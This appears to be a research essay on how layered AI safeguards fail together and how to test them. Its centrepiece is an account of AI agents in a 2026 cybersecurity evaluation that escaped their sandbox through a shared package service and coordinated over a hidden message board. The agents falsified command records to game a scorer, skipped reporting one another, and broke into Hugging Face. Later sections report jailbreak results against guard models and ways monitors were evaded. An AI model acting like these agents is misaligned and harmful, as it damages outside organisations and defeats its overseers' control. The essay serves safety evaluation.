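The errors of models with very different ability may overlap less than those of equally good models from rival companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of a leading model and a small open-weight model had an average correlation of only 0.07. The leading judges from three companies were wrong about 8% of the time and the small ones about 34%. With these averages, the two-layer formula gives a joint miss rate of roughly 3.6% for a leading judge paired with a small one, compared with 4.8% for two leading judges from different companies.

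The weaker judge would therefore be the better second layer for catching mistakes, even though it makes four times as many itself. But it is wrong on a third of cases, so it would probably also block many harmless actions. When judges voted, a panel of only the three leading judges did better (93.3%) than a larger panel that included small models (91.5%).

Layers can also differ in the information they use. Yang's rule layer matches patterns in text, so it is unaffected when a judge misunderstands what an action would do. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined probes that read the chat model's internal activity with separate classifier models that read the conversation. The probes seemed to pick up signals that the classifiers missed, and the two together could offer stronger protection than either alone. Because this work paired a probe with a different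 kind of filter, it is consistent with the finding that probes on two different models share errors.

However, a new type of judge can make the same mistakes as existing ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on marking work against a set of criteria. Their errors were correlated, and the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's high-confidence errors. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the criteria or disagreement among the people whose marks served as the standard.

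## How several safeguards failed in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

AI judges tend to fail together because they make similar mistakes about the same text. The safeguards around OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026 had less in common, ranging from network rules to on-call staff, but AI agents still got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI published its technical report on the incident on 26 August. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another.

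### From a missing file to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The trouble had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new research models.

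| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file, in a service that supplies software packages to all the sandboxes |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the service, and an OpenAI team notices both the notes and some of the internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff let the evaluation continue |
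| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the service, and staff rebuild it, which wipes the messages |
| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume, and agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems, until Hugging Face locks them out |
| 19–20 July | Another alarm leads OpenAI to stop the evaluations and connect them with the break-in |

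About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used the new message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Refusals and filters

OpenAI had deliberately weakened or removed the innermost safeguards. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had reduced refusals for hacking tasks and that it had turned off the classifiers that block such work in its products. The evaluation was meant to measure the most the models could do, and a refusal shows little about a model's ability.

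One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. But Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents as active on the board during the attack, and more than 90% of them took part. Many of those that took part had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

OpenAI later tested what its product safeguards would have done. When the models were given the instructions and software of its coding agent, Codex, their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI knew what had gone wrong when it ran the tests. Wijk and colleagues thought the classifiers would probably have blocked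 many of the agents' actions, but did not test this.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these evaluations. With that many agents, even a hundredfold reduction in each one's chance of starting an attack may not be enough. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1% chance of starting an attack, and better instructions cut that to 0.01%. The expected number of attackers falls from 200 to two, but if the agents act independently, there is still an 86% chance that at least one attacks.

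### Separation and network limits

The agents ran in separate containers that had no direct route to the internet and got software packages from the shared service. According to Wijk and colleagues, that kind of service is not designed to stop its users from communicating. Agents could leave messages there without having to defeat a safeguard, because nothing separated them at that point.

Agents got past the network limits by exploiting flaws in the package service, which had its own internet access so that it could fetch packages. The flaws let agents send their own requests through the service. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent that had already taken control of the virtual machine around its container. The agent then reached the internet through the package service, a route those controls did not cover.

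OpenAI's repairs in early July had the same weakness. Staff removed the login that the sandboxes shared, blocked the known routes to administrator rights and restricted the requests that agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. Two days later, agents were online again through the rebuilt service and had found a different way to leave messages. Flaws in the package service seem to have been interchangeable, like the memory errors in Apple's software. OpenAI blocked the sandboxes' access to the service on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

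### Monitoring

A conventional security tool raised an alarm on 27 June after detecting a program probing other machines on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The tool and the investigation had both worked, but on-call staff did not think the findings justified stopping the run.

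The alert on 5 July came after the agents overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing during the attack on Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The monitor most likely to have caught the attack was missing. OpenAI already used models to read the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but it had focused this monitoring on coding rather than research workloads. A classifier that blocks hacking would have spoiled the evaluation's measurement, but a monitor that only alerts staff would not have, so the evaluation's purpose does not explain the gap.

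The agents did not report one another either. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

### Activity records

Wijk and colleagues found command results that agents had falsified in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. Every case they found was a small and obvious test. None of the many attempts they saw to edit records afterwards succeeded, although they could not rule out having missed a more skilful forgery.

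The agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for cheating as well. OpenAI's version did not, so submitting the flags would have been enough.

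OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That seems to conflict with the 96 transcripts, but the statement is in a passage about cheating during training, so it may refer to different runs.

The agents did not alter their written reasoning, which often described the forgery openly. The reasoning was therefore the most reliable record, but nobody was monitoring it. The forgery could have misled a monitor that read only commands and results, but one that also read the reasoning would have had a good chance of noticing.

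### Human response

OpenAI staff saw signs of the problem three times before the attack on Hugging Face. A team noticed the messages and internet access in late May, responders found the message board on 27 June, and security staff discovered on 5 July that someone had taken over the package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July response did not know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Staff therefore treated the problem as a compromised service, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

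Rebuilding the service erased the messages, but the models kept what they had learned. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first board, and OpenAI found that its training had rewarded improvised communication. OpenAI thinks this probably made the agents in July more likely to come up with the idea of a message board.

The response on 19 July was much stronger, but the agents got through the remaining barriers before staff could expel them. The alarm came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a machine beneath the package service. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, so a slower response might have put that tool at risk.

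### Failures with a common cause

Most of the failures trace back to a few conditions that each weakened several safeguards.

| Condition | Safeguards it weakened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability | Refusals, classifiers, product instructions, automatic review of risky actions |
| All the sandboxes used one package service | Separation between agents, network limits |
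| Agents took control of the machines around their containers | Sandboxes, activity records |
| Agents shared what they discovered | Any barrier that one agent had already got past |

At least four of the safeguards in OpenAI's products were missing or weakened in this evaluation, so anyone who assumed it had the same protections would have overestimated its safety. One decision removed or weakened them all, so it makes little sense to multiply their failure rates. The decision was defensible as long as the sandbox held, but it made the evaluation's safety depend almost entirely on the sandbox.

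The flaws in the package service were separate, and fixing one did not fix the next. The common cause was the service, which every sandbox could reach and which had internet access.

The message board was a different kind of common cause, because it could help agents get past barriers that had no part or flaw in common. Suppose an attack has to get past four independent barriers, and each agent has a 1% chance of finding a way past each one. A single agent has a 1 in 100 million chance of getting past all four. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about seven in a million. If they share every discovery, and each discovery works for all of them, only one agent needs to find a way past each barrier, and the chance that all four barriers fail is 99.6%.

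During the attack, agents shared discoveries that others could use, although real discoveries can be hard to reuse. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the agents' board. The next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose files, and another agent reproduced the method and posted it. Wijk and colleagues report that the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%. Once agents could run code on one server, they gained high-level access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

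Ending a run also did not undo the progress its agents had made. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model, in a separate evaluation, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights over the package service.

The agents in July got past the barriers one at a time and kept what they had gained, like an attacker who can guess two secrets separately. OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several independent controls, so that a group of agents would have to get past all of them simultaneously. Independent controls would certainly have helped, but a defender gets the full benefit of independence only by noticing the first breach and undoing it before the attacker gets past the next barrier.

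The evaluation also gave many agents the same motive at once. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

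OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning, and staff let the run continue on 27 June. Neither failure traces back to anything in the table, because neither the package service nor the purpose of the evaluation required it. The two failures could still be related if people at OpenAI generally assumed that research inside a sandbox was low-risk, but the published accounts do not establish this.

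### What ended the attack

Some of Hugging Face's defences worked. It rejected some requests as coming from bots, and a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that had obtained one server's credentials could not use them to read the company's wider store of secrets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the intrusion and worked out what had happened largely with its own AI. It locked the agents out on 13 July, about two days after they first extracted secrets from its servers.

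By then the attack had already lost most of its force. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the most important coordinators still running. By early that day, all eleven agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many agents stopped at once, but they suspect that an outside process killed them, since none had discussed running out of budget at that time.

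Nobody has identified that shutdown as a safeguard, so it shouldn't be credited to the stacked safeguards. The layer known to have ended the attack on Hugging Face was Hugging Face's own. OpenAI's monitoring and staff ended only the later activity on OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face's defenders did not share OpenAI's package service, test settings or on-call team, which may be why they caught an attack that OpenAI had missed.

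### Agents that were poor at hiding

METR had studied a related danger a few months earlier, and its Frontier Risk Report on February and March 2026 found that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, but they were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent. METR concluded that the agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company.

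The July agents fit that description fairly well. They overloaded a service until it crashed, discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning and left tens of thousands of messages where staff could have read them. Each time OpenAI investigated an alarm, it found unauthorised activity. But METR's conclusion depends on an active investigation, and OpenAI had none under way while its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so the agents went unnoticed for several days without needing stealth.

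METR also reports that companies' monitors caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and that people or agents could disable or fool them. A METR researcher playing an AI inside Anthropic did this with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if monitors had also read the researcher's notes. This fits the July evidence that an agent's reasoning can reveal what it is doing even when other records are unreliable.

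METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish, or to seem to finish. The July agents were likewise trying to pass a test. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent trying to stay hidden from people would have more reason to disguise its reasoning, so a monitor that would have caught the July attack might miss an attack by such an agent.

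### What one incident can establish

We can't estimate from this incident how correlated OpenAI's safeguards are. To calculate a joint miss rate, we would need to know how many harmful attempts there were and which layers caught each one, including attempts that failed early and attracted no attention.

Incidents are also a selected sample, because an attack usually becomes public only after every layer has failed. Suppose three independent layers each miss 10% of attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, about ten get past all three. An investigator who studied only those ten would see every layer fail every time, as if the failures were perfectly correlated. The best evidence that the July failures had a common cause is therefore the mechanism, such as a service that connected every sandbox, rather than the number of layers that failed.

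OpenAI has searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour. Such a search could supply the missing cases if it recorded which safeguards caught each one.

Outsiders could check only part of what happened. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and looked almost entirely at activity between 7 and 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's response. Most public information on those subjects comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the incident looked, although its report includes several embarrassing details.

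OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' account. The researchers state that, apart from the removals they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. An early set of about 285 transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, but the researchers asked for more access, and the final set covered a little over 90%.

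The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They noticed no deliberate deception, but were not confident they would have detected it. The investigation therefore depended on a monitor closely related to the agents it was examining, and the figures for motives and falsified records are best read as rough estimates.

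## How to test a stack of AI safeguards

Unlike the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, testers in a control evaluation launch the attempts themselves, so they know how many there were and can record which layers caught each one. If they test the layers together and make enough attempts, they can measure how often layers fail on the same attempt.

### Three questions about one stack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which they released in August 2026 and have since revised, Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

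- Can the same harmful request get past each layer when the attacker fits the attack to that layer?
- Do the layers miss the same input?
- How often does an attacker get past the assembled stack?

The first question is about requests, and the second is about particular wordings of them. Suppose an attacker has 100 harmful requests and faces two filters. For every request, the attacker finds one wording that gets past the first filter and another that gets past the second, so all 100 requests can get past each filter. But if each filter catches the wordings that beat the other, none of the 200 wordings gets past both.

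The third question is still open because the attacker has not yet tried to beat both filters at once. A search for wordings that get past both might succeed for 60 of the requests or for none. Layers can also affect one another when combined. If one layer rewrites the request, the next receives a version that was not in any test of that layer alone.

The formula for the joint miss rate of two layers applies to the second question, since it assumes that both layers see the same cases. A company that deploys the stack needs the answer to the third question. Even specialists confuse these questions. For example, an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper measured the first but described the result as layers failing on the same inputs.

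### Seven layers and two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. One was a guard model, a classifier that reads both requests and answers. The others were two probes, two filters that look for unusual text, a system prompt that urges the model to refuse harmful requests, and an aggregator, which has the model answer several altered copies of a request and goes with the majority. The researchers fitted an automated attack to each layer in turn and used it to seek answers to 100 harmful requests, running every search three times.

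They also ran the attack three times with no safeguards. It succeeded on about 74% of requests, and two runs tended to succeed on the same ones, with an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests get past the model's own refusals more easily than others. Two layers that did nothing would therefore show a correlation of about 0.6.

Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so the layers were far from independent. The highest correlation was 0.026 above the level without safeguards. The three estimates behind that level ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so no pair clearly exceeded it, and there is no evidence that any particular pairing was responsible for the correlation. By one estimate, 71% of the correlation was explained by differences in how hard the requests were, the effect Eckhardt and Lee described for software.

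Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the test with a second attack, which worked differently and tried about a thirtieth as many candidates per request.

| Safeguard | Success rate of first attack | Success rate of second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| System prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Each of the other four | 72–75% | 21–24% |

The guard model let through 3% of attempts under the first attack and 19% under the second. The second attack made far fewer tries, so extra effort cannot explain the difference. The guard model seems to have added little against the second attack, since only 22% of attempts succeeded against the model alone. The system prompt did nothing against the first attack but was the most effective layer against the second. A tester who used only one attack would have picked the wrong layer for the other.

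An attacker who can use both attacks does better still. At least one of them got past the guard model in 64 of 300 attempts (21%), which covered 100 requests tried three times each.

The researchers repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, another small model from 2023, and tested only attacks that fit in a single message, so their percentages are weak evidence about current products. Their controls are more useful, and running the attack with every safeguard switched off is one of the easiest.

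### Layers that change nothing

To answer the second question, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from the searches and ran every layer on all of them. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but neither had blocked any of the prompts, so the correlation is not evidence of a shared weakness. Four of the seven layers left the model's own response unchanged on nearly all 800 prompts. The researchers could see this only because they had also run the prompts with no safeguard.

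A high block rate can overstate how much a safeguard helps. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but barely reduced the number of harmful answers, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed to produce one anyway.

### Separate results and the assembled stack

Without the guard model, six layers remained. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 47% of requests got past every one of the six when each layer was tested separately. When the attack targeted all six together, 57% got past. The best layer alone let through 65%, so adding the other five reduced the share getting through by about 7 percentage points, rather than the 17 expected from the separate tests.

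Multiplying the six separate rates would have given 14%. That is too low, partly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying counts those refusals six times.

The researchers also attacked four pairs of layers as assembled stacks, and each pair let through about 7 to 9 percentage points more requests than estimated from the separate tests. They attribute such gaps to interactions between layers, but chance could explain much of the gap for pairs, because an attack does not succeed on the same requests every time. If two runs against the undefended model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on only about 67%, which is 7 points lower even with no layers involved. Whatever the cause, the combined estimate is too optimistic because it counts a request only if every separate search happened to succeed, whereas a real attacker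 needs one search to succeed against the whole stack.

Separate tests also understated the false alarms. When the researchers tested the layers separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one layer. The assembled seven-layer stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. On another set of 400 harmless requests, it refused 398. A stack can get a low miss rate by blocking almost everything, so the miss rate and the false alarm rate should be reported together.

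### How many attempts a small failure rate needs

A stack that nobody has yet beaten in a test may still have a worrying miss rate. If the true joint miss rate is *p*, the chance of no joint failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

| To support a joint miss rate below | Attempts needed, with no joint failures |
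|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

One joint failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If a stack fails once in 30,000 attempts, the limit is therefore about 1.6 in 10,000.

Multiplying miss rates can replace these large tests only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a developer tests two layers separately on 300 harmful cases each, and neither layer misses any. Each test supports a miss rate below 1%, so the developer multiplies the two limits and claims a joint miss rate below 1 in 10,000. Testing that claim directly would take 30,000 attempts, but the developer has made only 600 and assumed independence in place of the rest. Without that assumption, the tests support only a joint miss rate below 1%, because we know only that the stack misses no more cases than its better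 layer does.

Even a small correlation between the layers' failures is enough to invalidate the claim. If two layers each miss 1% of cases, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint miss rate expected under independence, and a correlation of 0.1 makes it about eleven times as high, or roughly 1 in 900. A small joint test would probably not reveal the problem. At a joint miss rate of 1 in 900, a developer who ran both layers on the same 300 cases would have a 72% chance of seeing no joint failures.

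In a test with 30,000 attempts, later layers need to check only the attempts that earlier layers miss. If an automated filter misses 1%, a human reviewer behind it has to check only about 300.

The attempts also have to be independent. Against Llama-2, the full seven-layer stack let through none of 300 attempts, which would support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. But those attempts covered only 100 requests, each tried three times. If the outcome depended entirely on the request, the test amounted to 100 attempts and supports an upper limit of only 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that they found no successful attack within their search budget, and they avoid calling the failure rate zero. Their caution is also right because the limit covers only the attack they used, and the guard model's record shows how much results can change with a different attack.

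Changing the format of a test can have a similar effect. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions, and no question was missed by all of them. The paper puts the upper limit on joint failure at about 3%. When the researcher removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, every model in the comparison missed the same 10 (13%). A monitor tested on choosing between two labels could show a similar drop in performance when it has to spot trouble in a long, untidy log in deployment.

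### Stacks that pass every pairwise test

If a developer tests ten layers two at a time to save effort, the results do not determine how often three or more layers fail together.

Suppose three layers each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful cases, and each pair misses 10 of the same cases. Every pair then looks independent, since 10% of 10% is 1%. The multiplication rule predicts that one case will get past all three layers. The actual number is ten if every pair misses the same ten cases, and zero if each pair misses a different ten. The miss rates are the same in both stacks, and the pairwise correlations are all zero.

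Correlations between pairs of models can underestimate how often a large group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), but a statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. The predictions were accurate for two models but increasingly too low as the number of models grew.

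The paper attributes this to a few problems that defeat every model at once. Such cases barely affect the pairwise correlations but set a minimum for the joint failure rate. Suppose 1% of harmful cases defeat every layer, and each layer independently misses about 9% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% overall, and the correlation between any two is only about 0.09. Yet ten layers together miss 1% of cases, and a hundred layers would miss the same share. A direct test would easily detect this, since 300 attempts against the whole stack would produce about three joint failures.

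### A sound test report

A developer who wants others to rely on a stack should publish at least the following:

- How many attempts testers made against the whole stack, how many got past, and what upper limit those numbers support
- Each layer's miss rate on the cases that all the other layers missed
- The components, settings and staff that the layers share
- What the attackers knew, and how much time and computing they could spend
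- The results with each layer removed

It should also include false alarms, a log of model versions, and a rule for whether a referral to a person counts as a catch. The last two mattered in Yang's study.

The second and last items are often more informative than a layer's own miss rate. For example, testers might run a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer on 10,000 harmful cases and find that 20 get past all three.

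| Layer | Missed when tested alone | Missed among cases the other two missed | Cases that get past the stack without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 1,000 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 50 |
| Monitor | 500 (5%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 40 |
| Reviewer | 500 (5%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 200 |

The monitor and the reviewer are equally good alone, but removing the monitor doubles the number of cases that get through, while removing the reviewer multiplies it by ten. If the company can improve only one layer, this table is a much better guide than the three separate miss rates. Multiplying those rates would have predicted 2.5 joint misses, but there were 20.

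Testers can fill in such a table only if every layer judges every case, including cases that another layer has already blocked. A working product usually stops checking a case once one layer blocks it. The last column is accurate only if attackers behave the same way when a layer is removed. Testers have to run new attacks on each reduced stack to find out what an adaptive attacker would do.

### Breaking the shared parts on purpose

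A list of shared components is much more useful if testers make each component fail and measure what happens. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) does this in simulation for panels of three AI reviewers, where two wrong verdicts let an unsafe task through. The panels failed 0.4% of the time when the reviewers' shared view of the task was sound and 99.6% of the time when it was faulty. Faults in a shared tool or shared retrieved documents did nearly as much damage.

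As with two layers that both struggle with the same tenth of cases, a tester who looked only at the faulty condition would have found no worrying correlation. Two of the reviewers failed 92.7% and 95.8% of the time in that condition, and they failed together 88.4% of the time, close to the 88.8% expected if their failures were independent. A fault present in 1% of tasks would raise the panel's overall failure rate from 0.4% to about 1.4%.

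The list should include ordinary settings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a single setting disabled both blocking and logging for chats by Anthropic's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. A thorough test of the public product would have missed this because the public product had a different setting.

### Who the attackers were

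A miss rate is hard to use without a description of the attackers, as the guard model's two results show. Their budgets matter as well as their methods. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic compared an automated attack system with bug bounties in which it had paid outsiders to find ways past its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system matched or beat the best human entry on all eight questions for each of three generations of classifier. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

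A classifier that survived a bounty in the spring may therefore have faced weaker attacks than anyone with a good model could run by the autumn. The same system also makes testing cheaper, so the sample sizes above are easier to reach. But Anthropic's comparison covers only classifiers, and a search that beats a classifier quickly may take much longer against a complete stack.

A tester's inside knowledge also affects the result. The person who got past Anthropic's internal monitors had spent weeks in the company with access to its systems, and METR (2026) thinks current models would find the same task very hard.

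### Graders that share the layers' mistakes

Testers also have to decide which attempts succeeded. When there are thousands, they usually use another AI model, which may share the blind spots of the layers being tested.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader declined to judge 240 of about 8,000 responses, mostly ones produced by the first attack. Most of these were successful attacks, so counting them as failures would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most layers. One of the researchers also labelled 618 responses by hand, without seeing the grader's verdicts, and judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 under the automated grading. Most of the 618 were difficult cases for the grader, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary responses.

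More AI graders would not necessarily fix this, because graders that share an error do not disagree about it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no number of graders can reveal a shared error through their scores alone. Testers need an outside reference, such as a person or a program that checks whether the harmful action worked. Afrin and Shihab recommend two references of different kinds, because a single reference's mistakes cannot be distinguished from an error that all the graders share.

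### Anthropic's safety arguments

AI companies have begun to publish arguments that their safeguards are sufficient. In 2025, Anthropic described each of its protections against misuse for weapons, including classifiers, monitoring, access controls and rapid response to new attacks, and then judged whether they were sufficient together. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers both its models and its safeguards, rates the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". It gives the same rating to the risk that they help people make known chemical or biological weapons.

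The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its case on misalignment with eight claims. One is that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knows about is "likely to be mitigated". For misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, the report rates mitigation as "somewhat likely".

These overall judgements are not failure rates for a stack. A reader cannot tell whether "likely" means nine times in ten or 999 in a thousand, or how far the judgement depends on two monitors failing separately. OpenAI concluded after the Hugging Face incident that each security goal needs several independent controls, but this is also a design rule without a measured failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy trials counted successful attacks on an assembled set of defences, but those defences protected a company network, not an AI model.

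Describing the overall risk in words may still be more honest than giving a number. No company can stage 30,000 realistic attempts at catastrophic sabotage, and multiplying guesses about several monitors would give a figure that looks precise with little evidence behind it. But a company can publish numbers for the part it did test, so readers can see how far its final judgement goes beyond them.

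A test report also has to say which part of the system was tested. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Three days later, it clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. Readers who had taken the result as a test of the full system would have been making the assumption that Alotaibi and Ahmed found to be unsafe.

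A new safeguard's agreement with an existing one does not show how much it would add to a stack. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That figure helps in deciding whether to replace the classifier, but not whether to stack the two, because a method that flagged exactly the same conversations would score 100% and catch nothing new.

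The better evidence is that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. Testers could measure what the new layer contributes by comparing the number of harmful conversations that only self-assessment caught with the number that every method missed. They should also check for a common cause of failure, because the same model holds the conversation and judges it, and whatever misled it the first time might mislead it again.

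Outside reviewers can check such arguments, but this doesn't test the stack itself. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the August report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither. METR, which published the review, expects different terms for future work.

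### The price of testing without safeguards

Testers who remove layers also remove protection from people outside the test. OpenAI's evaluation in July was the worst example, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four others, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that come with released models.

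The UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Claude Mythos 5, again with those safeguards off. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

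Testers can avoid some of this danger by recording a set of attempts once and replaying them through every combination of layers, so that no agent has to act again. They can use replay to answer the second of the three questions, about shared inputs, but not the third, because recorded attempts do not adapt to the layers. Replay also works badly for layers that change what the model does next. For live tests with layers removed, the remaining barrier must not depend on the layers under test. A network with no physical connection to the outside is one example.

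Cost also limits live tests. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy cost $168, so 30,000 attempts at that price would cost about $5 million, not including the network or staff. Testing a chat filter costs far less because each attempt is a single message. Testers could therefore support a claim of one failure in 10,000 for some chat safeguards, but probably not yet for stacks that guard against long attacks by agents.

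Counting the failures also takes work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents like the four above, but missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four. It later searched about 481 million, of which 9.2 million needed a second look, and found no other incidents as serious. A developer who reports no joint failures should also report how thoroughly it searched for them.

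### Separate tests as diagnosis

Separate tests of each layer are still useful. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend keeping them because they take few resources and show which layers have any effect. Their seven-layer stack on Vicuna let through about 2% of the first attack. That figure alone does not show that the guard model did nearly all the blocking, or how vulnerable the stack would be to an attack that the guard model handled badly.

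Testing safeguards separately can also help identify which ones to combine. The guard model was strongest against the first attack and the system prompt against the second, so each might stop attacks that the other misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed did not attack the two combined, and only such a test could confirm this.

A good stack also produces too few joint failures to help a developer decide what to repair. If it misses one attack in 10,000, a test with 30,000 attacks yields about three joint failures. The same test might yield hundreds of misses by each layer, which a developer can sort by cause. Separate results for each layer are therefore more useful than a joint miss rate for planning repairs. A graph of attack routes can help testers decide which kinds of attack to include.

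If testers record which layer stops each attack on the whole stack, as Apple's attack team did, they can use the same attacks to test the stack and diagnose its layers. They then don't have to split their budget between the two kinds of test.
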